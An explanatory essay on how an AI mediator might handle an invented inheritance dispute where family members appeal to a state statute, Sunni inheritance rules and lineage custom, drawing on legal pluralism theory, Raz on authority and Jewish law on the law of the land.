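# AI Mediation Between Parties Who Appeal to State, Religious and Customary Law

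## Background: one inheritance dispute under three laws

AI mediation across legal systems is the use of AI to help settle a dispute in which the parties rely on different bodies of law, such as state statutes, religious rules or community custom. Legal pluralism, the presence of several legal or law-like orders in one social space, long predates computers. The newer question is how a chatbot should respond when members of one family ask it who should inherit what, and each has a different law in mind.

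### The estate and the claims on it

A man dies without a will. He has no debts and no living parents, and the relatives relevant to the dispute are his widow, a son, a daughter and a brother. He leaves savings of 240,000 (the currency does not matter) and a plot of land that his lineage (the wider family descended from a common ancestor) regards as its own. The family and the statute that the widow cites are invented.

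The widow relies on state law, the rules that a government makes or recognises and that its courts enforce. Under the statute, she, the son and the daughter each take a third, or 80,000. The son relies on religious law, rules that believers consider binding because they come from a religious source. Under the Sunni rules of inheritance, the widow takes one eighth, and the son takes twice as much of the rest as the daughter. The brother relies on customary law, rules that bind a community through its own practice and institutions, and he says the plot cannot be divided or sold. The daughter has not taken a side. They ask an AI assistant for help.

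| Share of the savings | State statute | Sunni rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widow | 80,000 | 30,000 | −50,000 |
| Son | 80,000 | 140,000 | +60,000 |
| Daughter | 80,000 | 70,000 | −10,000 |
| Brother | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The son's figures follow a fixed procedure. *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 12,500 worked inheritance cases in Arabic, describes the steps: list the surviving relatives, strike out those whom a closer relative blocks, give the fixed shares, and pass whatever is left to the residuary heirs. The widow's fixed share comes from Qur'an 4:12, which gives wives an eighth of what a husband leaves, after bequests and debts, if there are children (Qarai, 2005, *The Qur’ān with a Phrase-by-Phrase English Translation*). One eighth of 240,000 is 30,000. The children divide the remaining 210,000 into three parts of 70,000, two for the son and one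 for the daughter. Two adjustments exist for cases where the fixed shares add up to more or less than the estate, but neither applies here because the children take everything the widow does not.

The Philippines has written the same rules into a statute, the *Code of Muslim Personal Laws* (1977). A widow takes one eighth if her husband also left a child (Article 112), and a son takes twice a daughter's share (Article 117). A brother can inherit as a residuary, but the son excludes him. Without the son, the same articles would give the widow 30,000, the daughter half the estate, or 120,000, and a full brother the remaining 90,000. More generally, Bouchekif and colleagues note that a mistake at an early step carries through to the final shares.

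The plot is harder, because the parties disagree about whether the dead man owned it. Under Article 92 of the Philippine code, an inheritance includes property of any kind, "whether ancestral or acquired", so a son who followed that provision would divide the land along with the money. The stipulated statute fixes the shares in whatever the man owned but does not settle whether he owned the plot. The brother says the man used the land only as a member of the lineage and so could not leave it to anyone.

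Real customs are often less absolute than the brother's. A Ghanaian judgment published by judy.legal relies on an 1899 ruling that the head of a family can sell family property "with the concurrence of the elder members". The invented case stipulates a flat ban on sales, which makes it harder than some real cases would be.

### What it means to appeal to an authority

The widow, the son and the brother each appeal to a different normative system, meaning a body of rules that a group treats as binding, with its own sources and its own people entitled to interpret it. The source of the widow's system is legislation, which judges interpret. The son's system draws on the Qur'an, the tradition of the Prophet and the reasoning of jurists. The brother's system is based on the practice of the lineage, as interpreted by its head and elders.

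Sunni law has four branches, or schools, each called a madhhab, which accept one another as valid although their rulings differ. A Philippine court that settles a Muslim's estate must take his madhhab into account, and if nobody knows which it was, the court may prefer the Shafi'i school (Article 134). A single rule can also belong to two systems. The widow's eighth is religious law for the son wherever he lives, and it is also state law in the Philippines, where a judge appointed by the president interprets it. To know which system someone is appealing to, one therefore has to ask whose authority stands behind the rule for that person, because its wording doesn't show this.

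Suppose the widow tells the assistant three things: she would like 80,000, she needs enough to live on until she finds work, and the law gives her 80,000. The first is a preference, and the second is an interest, the need behind a demand. The third is an appeal to a normative system, and it differs in kind from the other two, even though the sum is the same as in the first.

Boer and Sileno (2026), in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, a chapter on AI and institutions, treat norms, including legal norms, as reasons for or against doing something. They also use the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's analysis, in which one person's claim and another's duty are the same relation seen from opposite sides. If the statute governs the estate, the son has a duty to leave the widow her third. If it does not, she has a wish that he may choose whether to meet, because her preference alone puts no duty on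 anyone.

An appeal to authority can be mistaken in a way that a preference cannot. The widow knows best what she wants, but she may have misread the statute, and the brother may have overstated the custom, so someone else is entitled to correct them. Such an appeal also involves people outside the conversation. If the plot belongs to the lineage, the brother is speaking for cousins and perhaps for future generations, and he may think he has nothing of his own to bargain with.

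Each legal system determines which of its rules people can change by agreement, so an outsider can't assume that all of them can be changed or that none can. Under Article 106 of the Philippine code, for example, a bequest to someone who already inherits becomes valid if the heirs ratify it, even though the Islamic shares look rigid.

### Advice, mediation, arbitration and adjudication

The assistant's duties depend on what kind of help the family has asked for. An assistant has no licence that can be revoked, so "duty" here means a standard of conduct that designers can build to and others can check.

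Advice is information or a recommendation that the person who asked is free to ignore. An adviser to the widow should give her accurate information and serve her interests. It should tell her that the statute would give her 50,000 more than the rules her son cites, how to claim it, how much a lawsuit might cost, and how suing might harm her relationship with her children. It owes the son honesty about the facts, but it need not protect his share.

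In mediation, a third party helps disputants reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. *The Singapore Convention on Mediation* (Morris-Sharma, 2025), a lecture by the chair of the negotiations that produced that treaty, quotes the treaty's definition of mediation, which applies whatever the process is called and describes the mediator as a person "lacking the authority to impose a solution upon the parties". The treaty covers international commercial settlements and excludes family and inheritance matters, so only its definition is relevant to this family. Morris-Sharma also describes mediation as focusing on the parties' interests, while other procedures give priority to their legal rights and positions. That focus is an attraction in most commercial disputes, but three of the four people in this family have come with a legal position, and at least two of them may believe that the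 dispute is about the position itself.

A mediator works for none of the parties. Under the American Bar Association's *A Lawyer's Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications* (2025), an ethics opinion on lawyers who act as mediators, the mediator must tell any party without a lawyer that the mediator does not represent them, and must explain how a mediator's role differs from that of a lawyer representing a client. According to FedArb's (2026) summary of the opinion, such a mediator may not, among other things, make misleading statements about the strength of a party's case or suggest that a proposed settlement is in a party's "best interest". The opinion does not bind mediators who are not lawyers, and it was not written for software. However, the American Arbitration Association, in *How to Avoid Common Ethical Mistakes as a Neutral or an Advocate*, considers it instructive for all neutrals.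 In the example, "You would do better under the statute" is sound advice if given to the widow alone, but a mediator who writes it where the son can read it is taking her side.

In arbitration, the parties agree in advance to accept a private arbitrator's decision, and courts may enforce the award. An assistant acting as arbitrator would need the consent of everyone the award would bind, including the daughter. It would also need to know which rules to apply before it started, and this family has not agreed on that. It would then have to hear each of them and decide by the agreed rules, even if it could think of a settlement that everyone would like better.

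Adjudication is decision by a body whose authority does not depend on the parties' agreement to it. A state court is the usual example, since the widow can sue the son there whether or not he accepts the court's authority over his father's estate. Boer and Sileno describe the work of such a body as making explicit what each side owed the other before things went wrong, and then attaching a response. They also ask anyone who proposes to automate this work how a person's objection to the result would reach someone with the power to change it. A chatbot that a family opens on a phone has no such authority and no such route for objections, and the danger is that someone will treat its answer as a ruling anyway.

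The Philippine code separates most of these roles. Shari'a courts decide cases. A jurisconsult, a scholar appointed by the president, gives written opinions on Muslim law to any interested party who asks, and may decline a question for good reason. The code also provides for Agama Arbitration Councils. In a divorce, each spouse nominates a representative to a council chaired by the court's clerk, and the council reports to the court, which then issues the order. In certain minor cases, a council tries to help the parties settle amicably. Despite the name, neither task is arbitration in the sense above, because the council's decision does not bind anyone.

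### Chatbots and online dispute resolution

Boer and Sileno describe the chatbots people now use as a large neural network that has learned to predict and generate text (a language model), inside further layers of software that keep a dialogue going. Developers then shape the output with more training, some of it based on human ratings of answers. The model composes a reply from patterns it has learned and from what the user has typed. It can look up a family's law in a register only if someone has connected it to one. If the daughter asks only "What is my share of my father's savings?", then 80,000 and 70,000 are both fluent and well-supported replies, and the question gives no basis for choosing between them.

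Online dispute resolution, or ODR, is older. It means using software to negotiate, mediate or decide disputes. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The UNCITRAL Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution* notes that ODR has no universal definition. The definition in the Technical Notes, by the United Nations trade law commission, covers any mechanism that resolves disputes through electronic communications. In slides on the Notes, Dennis describes the usual order as intake to diagnose the problem, negotiation, mediation if negotiation fails, and possibly arbitration.

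Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, trace online dispute resolution to the mid-1990s, when online buyers and sellers who lived far apart had disputes over sums too small to take to court. eBay built an early system with several tiers, much of it automated. Courts and tribunals later adopted the method, at first for small claims and traffic cases and now also for some family and eviction cases. Writers in the field call the technology the "fourth party", alongside the two disputants and the human neutral whom it supports or replaces. Disputants and neutrals have both since begun to use language models. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy report tools that help a party judge the strength of a case and tools that recommend outcomes to mediators and arbitrators, and some judges have begun to use such tools on their own initiative.

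### One user or several

An online dispute resolution (ODR) platform usually registers both parties at intake, so its operator can identify them. A general chatbot usually has only one user in a conversation, which changes what it can responsibly do.

When the widow writes alone, the assistant has only her account. She may leave out that her husband was a practising Muslim, or that his lineage has farmed the plot for generations. The assistant's natural role is to advise her. The son can later get conflicting advice from the same product, and both sets of advice may be good. Two lawyers from one firm could not normally advise opposing sides of one case, but the rules for lawyers were not written to settle whether one company's model should.

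When all four write in one conversation, each reads every reply. The assistant can ask the brother whether the custom forbids a sale in all circumstances, and the others can dispute his answer. It can also do damage more quickly, because if it suggests a figure before anyone else does, everyone may bargain from that figure.

A conversation can change from advising one party to mediating between two without anyone saying so. The widow asks for advice on Monday and mentions that she would settle for 60,000. On Thursday she adds the son to the same thread and asks the assistant to help them both. By then the assistant has advised her and holds a confidence that would be worth money to him. He has no way of knowing either fact unless someone tells him.

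## What legal pluralism means

The widow, the son and the brother would each call their own rules law. Scholars have argued for decades about whether all three could be right. A mediator's answer affects the brother most, because no parliament enacted the rules he relies on.

In the broad sense, legal pluralism only requires different legal orders to coexist. Gordon Woodman's review of the early debate describes a stricter definition by the jurist Jacques Vanderlinden, which requires the different rules to apply to identical situations. The family's savings meet that definition too, since the statute and the Sunni rules both cover them.

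*Ubiquity of Legal Pluralism and Its Consequences* (Tamanaha, 2023) cites an estimate that 57% of the world's people live in societies that recognise both state and customary law. Wealthy countries have overlapping laws as well. At the time of Tamanaha's talk, 38 American states had legalised medical marijuana while federal law still made possession a crime, so a patient could comply with one law while breaking the other. Both rules are accepted as law because governments made them, but scholars disagree about whether rules from other sources are law. Such rules are applied when a church court annuls a marriage, a clan elder rules that a plot must stay in the lineage, a gang punishes a member for talking to the police, or an online marketplace suspends a seller under its terms of service.

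### Moore's semi-autonomous social field

In *Law and Social Change*, the anthropologist Sally Falk Moore (1973) looked at how people behave before considering what to call "law". She described the "semi-autonomous social field", a setting in which people can make rules and get others to follow them, but which remains open to outside intervention. Such a field may be an organisation or a loose set of people who deal with each other regularly.

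Her first example was the expensive end of New York's dress trade. The union contract limited working hours, but each design sold for only a short time, so contractors and workers broke the limits in busy seasons and the union's agent ignored it. In return, contractors gave the agent whiskey at Christmas and dresses for his wife that sold for $300 each. No court would have enforced these gifts, yet a contractor who stopped giving them would have lost his business. State law still mattered, because the agent received the gifts in exchange for not using his legal power to enforce the contract. Similarly, the widow's right to sue affects what the son will offer her, even if she never goes to court.

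Moore's second example came from her fieldwork in 1968 and 1969 among the Chagga, who farm the slopes of Mount Kilimanjaro in Tanzania. The government abolished private freehold ownership of land in 1963, but most Chagga went on living where they had before, with the same rights. The main change affected families who farmed land that another lineage had lent to their ancestors. These families had given the lenders beer or produce every year to acknowledge the loan. Now they stopped, and told the lenders to buy the borrowers' coffee trees and buildings or give up the land. Moore thought the legislators could hardly have intended this.

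The local group of kin and neighbours kept its power because a man depended on it for land, loans and witnesses. If he took a case to court without its support, his witnesses might not turn up. So a settlement for the family in the example could be valid under the statute and still fail if the lineage refused to cooperate.

All four test cases fit Moore's description, since the church, the lineage, the gang and the marketplace can each make rules and penalise people who break them, but she did not conclude that all of them have law. She thought one could study all binding rules together, but that it was often important to track who made a rule and who enforced it.

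### Weak and strong pluralism

In "What is Legal Pluralism?" (*Journal of Legal Pluralism and Unofficial Law*, 1986), John Griffiths attacked what he called legal centralism. According to Woodman, this is the view that law is and should be the state's alone, uniform for everyone and run by a single set of state institutions.

Griffiths distinguished two kinds of pluralism. In weak pluralism, the state permits other bodies of law and decides whom they cover. In strong pluralism, separate legal orders exist in one social group whether or not the state permits them. He thought weak pluralism was still centralist, because the state decided what counted as law.

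The Philippine code is an example of weak pluralism because a statute requires state judges to apply Islamic shares. As an example of strong pluralism, Tamanaha cites a fatwa, or formal religious opinion, from the Islamic Council of Europe, which says that a civil divorce granted at the wife's request does not end an Islamic marriage. People who accept the fatwa therefore still consider the woman married after a state court has divorced her, and they need no official's permission to do so.

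Whether each of the four cases is weak or strong pluralism depends on the country and sometimes on the subject. A church annulment belongs to weak pluralism where the state gives it civil effect, and to strong pluralism elsewhere. The elder may fall under both. For example, the Chagga lineages that Moore studied enforced garden boundaries that state law also protected, but they also held illegal hearings on witchcraft. The gang fits only the strong kind. The marketplace is closest to the weak kind, because courts will usually enforce its terms as a contract.

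Shahar, in *State, Society and the Relations Between Them*, objects that the distinction treats the state as a single body with a clear boundary. An elder who receives a government salary, and whose rulings one ministry honours and another ignores, would be hard to place on either side.

### Where law stops

In *Legal Pluralism*, Merry (1988) brought together research on colonised societies and newer research on industrial countries. The newer work included Stewart Macaulay's idea of "private government", in which private bodies govern and may copy the forms of public law. That describes the marketplace well if it has a written code and an appeals team. Merry also showed how state law shapes its alternatives. Papua New Guinea created village courts in 1973 as an informal alternative to state courts, but the magistrates in one study sat at tables with the national flag and pressed for uniforms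 and handcuffs.

Merry asked at what point a scholar of legal pluralism is "simply describing social life", but she offered no test for telling law from other rules. She thought calling every form of order law confused the analysis. She also considered state law fundamentally different from the rest, because it has the state's force and prestige behind it. On her account, a mediator may respect the widow's law and the brother's law equally, but should not assume they are equally powerful.

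Tamanaha developed her doubt into an objection. In *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations*, he sorts most definitions of law into two groups. Some define law by its function of keeping order within a group. But habit, morality and the exchange of favours also keep order, so these definitions cover clubs and business partnerships. Others also require a form, such as institutions that make and apply rules, and these cover corporations and universities. One leading pluralist, Paul Berman, has found law in how strangers behave while waiting in line. In 2006 Griffiths himself gave up the word "law" for this kind of theory and proposed "normative pluralism" instead.

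Some pluralists kept their position. In *Who's Afraid of Legal Pluralism?*, von Benda-Beckmann complains that the debate fixates on whether law must come from the state and neglects other parts of the definition of law.

Tamanaha himself holds that law is whatever people collectively recognise as law. He takes the idea from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that state law ultimately rests on shared recognition. But Hart classed customary law as "pre-legal" because it lacked developed rules for recognising, changing and applying other rules. Tamanaha objects that Hart used state law as the standard for all law. Philosophers, in turn, criticise pluralists. *Legal Pluralism and Analytical Jurisprudence*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, argues that pluralists wrongly accuse mainstream legal theorists of equating law with the state.

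Tamanaha's test roughly follows the ordinary use of the word "law". Under it, the church court applies law, and so does the elder if his community regards its rules as law. The gang's code and the marketplace's terms normally do not count as law, because the people who live with them call them rules or terms.

It is hard to decide whose recognition counts. Tamanaha accepts that colonial law was law even though the colonised people did not at first recognise it, because the colonisers and their officials did. In 1877 New Zealand's chief justice declared that the Māori had no body of law. On Tamanaha's account he was wrong, because Māori communities recognised their law and lived by it. By the same reasoning, the lineage's rules can be law even if the widow thinks they are nonsense. That doesn't make them binding on her, and a mediator who treats the two questions as one will mislead her.

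### Law that earns its standing

Moore, Griffiths and Tamanaha all look for law in what people do and believe. Green and Hendry (2020), in *Non-Positivist Legal Pluralism and Crises of Legitimacy in Settler-States*, think this leaves out why law deserves respect. Legal positivists hold that a rule's validity depends on its source, not its merits. Green and Hendry instead hold that a legal order exists partly because it has a moral value, which they call legality or the rule of law (roughly, government by rules instead of by whim).

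They set four conditions for legal pluralism:

- Two or more sets of governing practices claim to govern the same people.
- Each can create rights and duties that are presumptively binding in morality, partly because of the value of legality.
- Some of the people involved believe that the two orders conflict.
- No institution has both the capacity and the legitimacy to resolve the conflict.

Under the last condition, which is unusual, there is no legal pluralism in this sense if a legitimate court can settle the matter, however many rules the parties cite. Green and Hendry, writing with Indigenous peoples in mind, argue that states such as Canada and Australia need a much stronger justification than usual to govern Indigenous communities, because of these states' colonial past. A state that resolves such a conflict on its own terms therefore treats an equal legal order unjustly.

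| Case | Moore: makes rules and secures compliance? | Griffiths: weak or strong? | Tamanaha: recognised as law? | Green and Hendry: has the value of legality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church court | Yes | Depends on the state | Yes | Probably, if it follows known rules |
| Clan elder | Yes | Often both | Yes, if the community does so | Probably, on the same condition |
| Gang's code | Yes | Strong | Usually not | No |
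| Terms of service | Yes | Closest to weak | Usually not | Doubtful, and a court can often settle the dispute |

This view explains better than the others why the elder deserves a kind of respect that the gang does not. But it requires someone to judge the moral quality of each order. Colonial officials once did this under "repugnancy" clauses, which let them strike down any custom they found contrary to "natural justice, equity, and good conscience". Green and Hendry could answer that they hold the state to the same standard and often find that it fails. A mediator who applied their test aloud would still have to tell one party that his law did not qualify.

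### Cover on courts that destroy law

In *Nomos and Narrative* (1983), the American legal scholar Robert Cover was concerned more with what judges do to law than with where law stops. He used the Greek word "nomos" for the normative world a community lives in, which includes its rules and the stories that give them meaning. Communities constantly create such meaning. A Mennonite congregation, for example, may read the United States Constitution in light of its own history of persecution and reach its own view of what religious freedom requires.

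Cover argued that a society therefore has too much law, and that courts exist to reduce it. A judge faced with several interpretations declares one of them to be the law and puts the state's force behind it. Cover called this role "jurispathic", or law-killing. The community must then give up its own interpretation or face the consequences of keeping it. If a state judge ruled that the plot had belonged to the dead man, the lineage would lose the field, and every other family in the lineage would learn that a court could divide its land too.

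Cover did not deny that disputes have to end. He discussed a Supreme Court case about a religious university that lost its tax exemption because it forbade interracial dating. He thought the state was right to refuse to subsidise racism, but criticised the court for relying on administrative policy instead of committing itself to a constitutional principle. He demanded that judges who destroy a community's law have a reason strong enough to justify it.

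### Living and codified custom

Cover's argument can apply even to a mediator with no power to enforce anything, because people can also displace law by writing down a single version of it. Living customary law is custom as a community practises it now. Codified custom is the version in handbooks, statutes and judgments, and colonial governments produced a great deal of it.

*Law as Imagination* (Araújo 2025) gives two examples of how customary law was written down. British authorities in Bechuanaland, now Botswana, commissioned the anthropologist Isaac Schapera to codify "native law", and his *Handbook of Tswana Law and Custom* appeared in 1938. From the 1950s to the 1970s, A. N. Allott led the Restatement of African Law project in London, which turned practices that varied with the circumstances into fixed categories that administrators could use. Colonial officials relied on chiefs and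 elders as informants, so the recorded custom was largely the older men's version. Araújo quotes the historian Terence Ranger, who observed that elders invoked tradition to keep the young from controlling land, and men invoked it to keep control of women.

The officials' expectations also shaped the record. Merry describes Francis Snyder's research on rice farmers in Senegal, where local people who knew European languages explained the law to the colonisers, who accepted the versions that best matched their own ideas about land ownership. Leopold Pospisil, who had written a book on the law of the Kapauku people of New Guinea, returned to find Dutch administrators using the book to decide what Kapauku law was.

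Scholars disagree about how much customary law colonial rule invented. Snyder concluded that customary law was a new creation of the colonial state. Tamanaha argues that official recognition did not create custom, because people had lived by it for generations and took most disputes to village tribunals outside the official system. The two positions are easier to reconcile if Snyder is describing the law officials applied and Tamanaha the law villagers practised.

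The brother's claim could have either origin. Araújo argues that the supposed rule that African societies recognised no private land rights was partly a colonial construction, which kept Africans out of the land market and dependent on chiefs. If the brother's lineage had a similar history, a ban on all sales in an old handbook would be weak evidence of what the lineage's members had once believed.

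Even an accurate record of customary law goes out of date. In a Chagga case that Moore followed, older custom would have given a mother's banana garden to her youngest son, but land had become so scarce that fathers were just as likely to divide such a plot between two sons. Moore's *Customary Law in One Area of 20th Century Africa* (2015) also describes a practice that keeps such rules in use. In 1993, a few days after a prosperous man died, his kin, neighbours and creditors met to confirm who would receive his property. A mediator who wanted to know that community's inheritance law would learn more from those people than from a code. This is a difficulty for language models, which learn mainly from text.

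### Indigenous law as reasoning

John Borrows and Val Napoleon, two leading scholars of Indigenous law in Canada, reject the picture of custom as habits that people follow without thinking. According to the British Columbia Law Institute's *Legal Pluralism in Canada* (2023), Borrows describes Canada as having three kinds of legal order: the common law from Britain, the civil law from France, and the legal traditions of Indigenous peoples, which existed before colonisation and still operate. In *Canada's Indigenous Constitution* (2010), he traces Indigenous law to custom and several other sources, including sacred teachings, observation of the natural world, formal proclamations and deliberation in councils.

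Napoleon points out that legal pluralism in North America is older than European settlement, because Indigenous peoples with different laws were already trading, marrying, making agreements and sometimes fighting with one another. With Hadley Friedland, she has developed a way of reading Indigenous stories much as law students read cases. The reader identifies the problem in a story, what the characters decide and why, and then compares several stories to see which principles recur.

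The Institute's *Legal Pluralism* (2023) retells a story of the Secwépemc people of British Columbia in which the Swan people and the Elk people have different legal orders and keep interfering in each other's affairs. The Swan chief believes that the trouble comes from ignorance, so he sends Porcupine to the Elk people with a message. At a feast, each side teaches the other everything it knows. Afterwards both live more easily, though neither adopts the other's law. Friedland reads the story as a guide to relations between self-governing nations.

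The Secwépemc also put the principle into practice in the eighteenth century, when they ended a war with the neighbouring Syilx through the Fish Lake Accord. The accord gave the Syilx rights to land and resources in part of Secwépemc territory. Each people went on governing itself, and the Secwépemc still regard the accord as unbroken.

Borrows cautions that a people may hold authority without using all of it. The Nisga'a, for instance, chose not to run their own court, but he argues that this did not leave their land without law. A mediator therefore can't infer from the lack of a tribunal or a written code that a community has no law. A published story isn't enough to establish what the law is either, since members may disagree about its lesson, just as lawyers disagree about precedents.

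### What a mediator has to decide

An AI mediator issues no ruling, so it can help the family without deciding what law is. It can leave open whether Hart or Tamanaha was right about custom and whether a legal order needs moral value to exist.

The mediator does have to decide whether each claim appeals to a rule or expresses a personal wish. To count as a rule, it only has to belong to a normative system, whether or not scholars would call that system law. The brother's claim meets this low threshold. A claim based on a gang's code might meet it too, so meeting it can't be a reason for deference. If the brother said that a gang would punish his sister for claiming her share, the mediator would be dealing with a threat, and her safety would come before any discussion of shares.

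The mediator also needs to know which version of a rule is under discussion. It can ask the brother whether the ban on sales comes from a book, a judgment or the lineage's current practice, and who else could confirm it. It needs a realistic view of what a state court would do if the talks failed, because that affects everyone's bargaining position, but it doesn't need to rank the three systems.

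An AI mediator's choice of words can rank the three kinds of law by accident. If it calls the statute "the law", the son's rules "beliefs" and the brother's rules "traditions", it has already taken the widow's side. Green and Hendry note that colonial states found it easier to suppress Indigenous legal orders after labelling them mere custom. "The statute", "the Sunni rules" and "the lineage's rules" are just as clear, and all four members of the family could accept them.

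## When rules from two systems really conflict

People who cite different laws may be disagreeing about something other than law. The widow and the brother could argue about statute and custom when they only disagree about who paid for the plot. Before treating a dispute as a clash between legal systems, a mediator should find out whether the parties disagree about the facts, how to classify something, what a rule requires, or which authority decides.

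### Four kinds of disagreement

Suppose the son says his father bought the plot from a neighbour, and the brother says the lineage allotted it to him when he married. They disagree about a fact that a receipt or a witness might settle. The whole family could accept the same receipt, whichever law each of them follows.

Now suppose everyone agrees that the lineage allotted the plot and that the man farmed it for thirty years. The widow says he owned the plot, because he chose the crops and kept the proceeds. The brother says he only had a right to use it, which ended when he died. They disagree about classification, that is, whether the plot is part of the estate at all. If the brother is right, the statute and the custom do not conflict over the land, because the statute divides only what the man owned.

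The outcome can depend heavily on how a transfer of property is classified. *Equitable Distribution and the Enforceability of Choice of Law Clauses* (Willig, 2023), by the presiding judge of an American rabbinical court, discusses a dying man who leaves his estate to his son Levi, on condition that it pass to a third party, Binyamin, when Levi dies. If Levi takes the estate as a gift, Binyamin eventually gets it, but if he takes it as an inheritance, the condition fails and it goes to Levi's own heirs. Under the Talmud, a gift to an heir counts as an inheritance. But the rabbi known as Chatam Sofer (1762–1839) argued that this holds only for people familiar with the Torah's language, and that a man who has always used state courts means a gift. By his argument, such a man's estate would go to Binyamin without any change to the rules of inheritance.

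People who accept a rule can still disagree about what it requires. The widow might concede that custom forbids selling the plot but ask whether it also forbids her to live there or to lease the field to a cousin. The head of the lineage and the elders are the people to ask.

The widow and the son agree that the savings belong to the estate, and they agree on what each law would give her. They disagree about which law has authority, so learning more about either one would not help.

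An argument about classification can conceal one about authority, because whether the man "owned" the plot depends partly on whose idea of ownership applies. A mediator can check by asking the widow and the brother whether each would give way if a state judge agreed with the other. If she would but he would not, he is contesting the judge's authority to classify the land, while she is contesting only the classification.

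### Strict and apparent conflicts

Two systems strictly conflict when one requires what the other forbids, so a person bound by both must break one. The son would face such a conflict if a state court ordered him to sell the plot and custom forbade the sale. But the statute in the example only permits an owner to sell, so if the son inherited the plot and kept it, he would comply with both the statute and custom.

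The same reasoning applies whenever one system permits what the other requires or forbids. Following the stricter system satisfies both, though it may be expensive, since a person who never sells valuable land gives up a lot of money.

The two laws only seem to be in strict conflict over the savings. The same 50,000 cannot go to both the widow and the son, but each law gives it to someone who is free to part with it. The statute lets the widow give some of her 80,000 to her son, and an adult heir under Sunni law owns his share and may give part of it away. Suppose the family agrees on 60,000 for the widow, 100,000 for the son and 80,000 for the daughter.

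| | Amount agreed | Starting from the statute | Starting from the Sunni rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widow | 60,000 | Has 80,000, gives 20,000 | Has 30,000, receives 30,000 |
| Son | 100,000 | Has 80,000, receives 20,000 | Has 140,000, gives 40,000 |
| Daughter | 80,000 | Has 80,000, no change | Has 70,000, receives 10,000 |

The widow can say that she gave her son 20,000 of her statutory share, and the son can say that he gave his mother 30,000 and his sister 10,000 out of his Islamic share. Each description is correct under the law the speaker follows, and neither has to accept the other's.

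The conflict becomes strict if the widow and the son both insist on their full claims. Her 80,000 and his 140,000 total 220,000, leaving the daughter 20,000, far less than either law gives her. An heir can give away only what he owns, so no heir can give away the plot if the brother is right about who owns it.

### Raz on authority

A mediator might instead propose 55,000 for the widow, because it is halfway between 80,000 and 30,000. The son could find this insulting, even though the 60,000 in the table would cost him more.

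The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority helps to explain why. People weigh most reasons against each other. The widow's need for money counts for one division, for example, and the son's debts might count for another. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that Raz thought an authority's directive combines two reasons: a reason to do what the authority says, whatever that is, and an "exclusionary" reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, an employee whose manager gives her a task should not refuse it on the grounds that another task would be more efficient, since the manager's decision was supposed to settle that. The manager's authority has limits, however, and she may still refuse if the task is dangerous or immoral.

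Raz used this idea to explain many things besides commands. In *Requiem for a Concept*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore lists among them promises, oaths, vows and the decisions of arbitrators, judges and sports umpires.

For the son, the verse that gives a widow an eighth is a directive of this kind. It has already settled the size of her share, so her needs and the length of the marriage are no longer reasons to change it. A mediator who proposes the midpoint brings those reasons back in and treats the Qur'anic share as negotiable. The widow could make the same objection about the statute, if she thinks parliament fixed a widow's share so that widows would not have to bargain for it. Neither party's law supports the figure of 55,000, and a mediator's inability to decide between the two laws does not justify proposing it.

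A gift avoids the problem because the verse excludes only some reasons. The verse settles what the son inherits but leaves him free to be generous afterwards. A mediator can therefore ask whether he would like to give his mother something out of his 140,000, even though asking him to agree that her share is 55,000 would offend him.

Philosophers dispute Raz's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some who think a directive is simply an especially forceful reason. If they are right, a strong enough reason on the other side could outweigh it, and the son would be wrong to insist that no circumstances could justify a different share. A mediator can leave this dispute unresolved, but it needs to know how the son himself understands the verse, which it can learn by asking him.

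Raz also argued that an authority is legitimate, roughly, if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgment. He called this the service conception. *Functional and Existential Authorities* (Cyr 2015) contrasts it with authority rooted in a group's identity. The brother's deference to the elders may be of the second kind. If he follows them because they are good at managing land, evidence that the widow would manage it better should make him reconsider, but that evidence is irrelevant if he follows them because doing so is part of belonging to the lineage.

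Raz thought the state claims far more authority than a manager does, because it claims that its laws exclude all of a citizen's other reasons for acting except those the law itself allows. A religious system may claim as much. Whether a believer can obey both then depends on his religion's rules about state law.

### Jewish law on the law of the land

In Jewish law (halakha), the main principle is *dina de-malkhuta dina*, "the law of the kingdom is law". It developed out of contact with secular law, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Conflict of Laws*. It makes some state law binding on Jews as a matter of Jewish law, but rabbinic authorities disagree about how much. According to the Jewish Press (2017), Maimonides limited it to matters in which the government has a fiscal interest, such as taxes and currency, while Nachmanides extended it to civil transactions for which the government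 prescribes a form.

They also disagree about why the principle binds. The Ran, a fourteenth-century rabbi, derived it from the king's ownership of the land, which lets him evict anyone who disobeys. Yeshivat Har Etzion, a rabbinical college, points out that on this view the principle does not apply to the kings of Israel, because the Land of Israel does not belong exclusively to the king. The Shulchan Arukh, a standard code of Jewish law, appears to apply it to them anyway.

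Almost all authorities agree that the principle does not extend to inheritance. Under halakha, daughters do not inherit if there are sons, and a wife does not inherit from her husband (Jachter 2006, *Yerushah and Dina DeMalchuta Dina*). If the family in the example were Jewish and the son relied on halakha, he would be the only heir to the 240,000. If his mother and sister took their thirds under the statute against his will, that would be theft under halakha.

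The leading ruling is by Rashba, a medieval rabbi in Barcelona, and concerns a family in Perpignan. A man, called Reuven in the ruling, gave his daughter a dowry when she married Shimon. She died leaving a daughter, who later died too. Reuven wanted the dowry back. He argued that the Jews of Perpignan customarily followed the non-Jewish rule that a husband does not inherit his wife's dowry, so anyone who married there had accepted that rule. He also argued that under the king's law, if a child died within a certain period, property from the mother's side went back to the mother's family.

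Willig reads Rashba as accepting the argument from custom but rejecting the one from the king's law. A couple can agree before marriage that the husband will not inherit from his wife, and a local custom counts as an unspoken agreement. But no agreement can change who inherits from a blood relative. Rashba wrote that anyone who relied on the king's law to do so was a thief and must return the money.

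Rashba disapproved even of the custom he enforced. He thought it was wrong for a Jewish community to adopt a rule because it was the law of the gentiles, although two people could use the same rule in a transaction because it was convenient. This comes close to Raz's distinction. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that to obey someone is to do what he says "because he tells you to do it". Rashba let people use the content of a foreign rule but not defer to its source. States usually require only that people do what the law says, whatever their motives.

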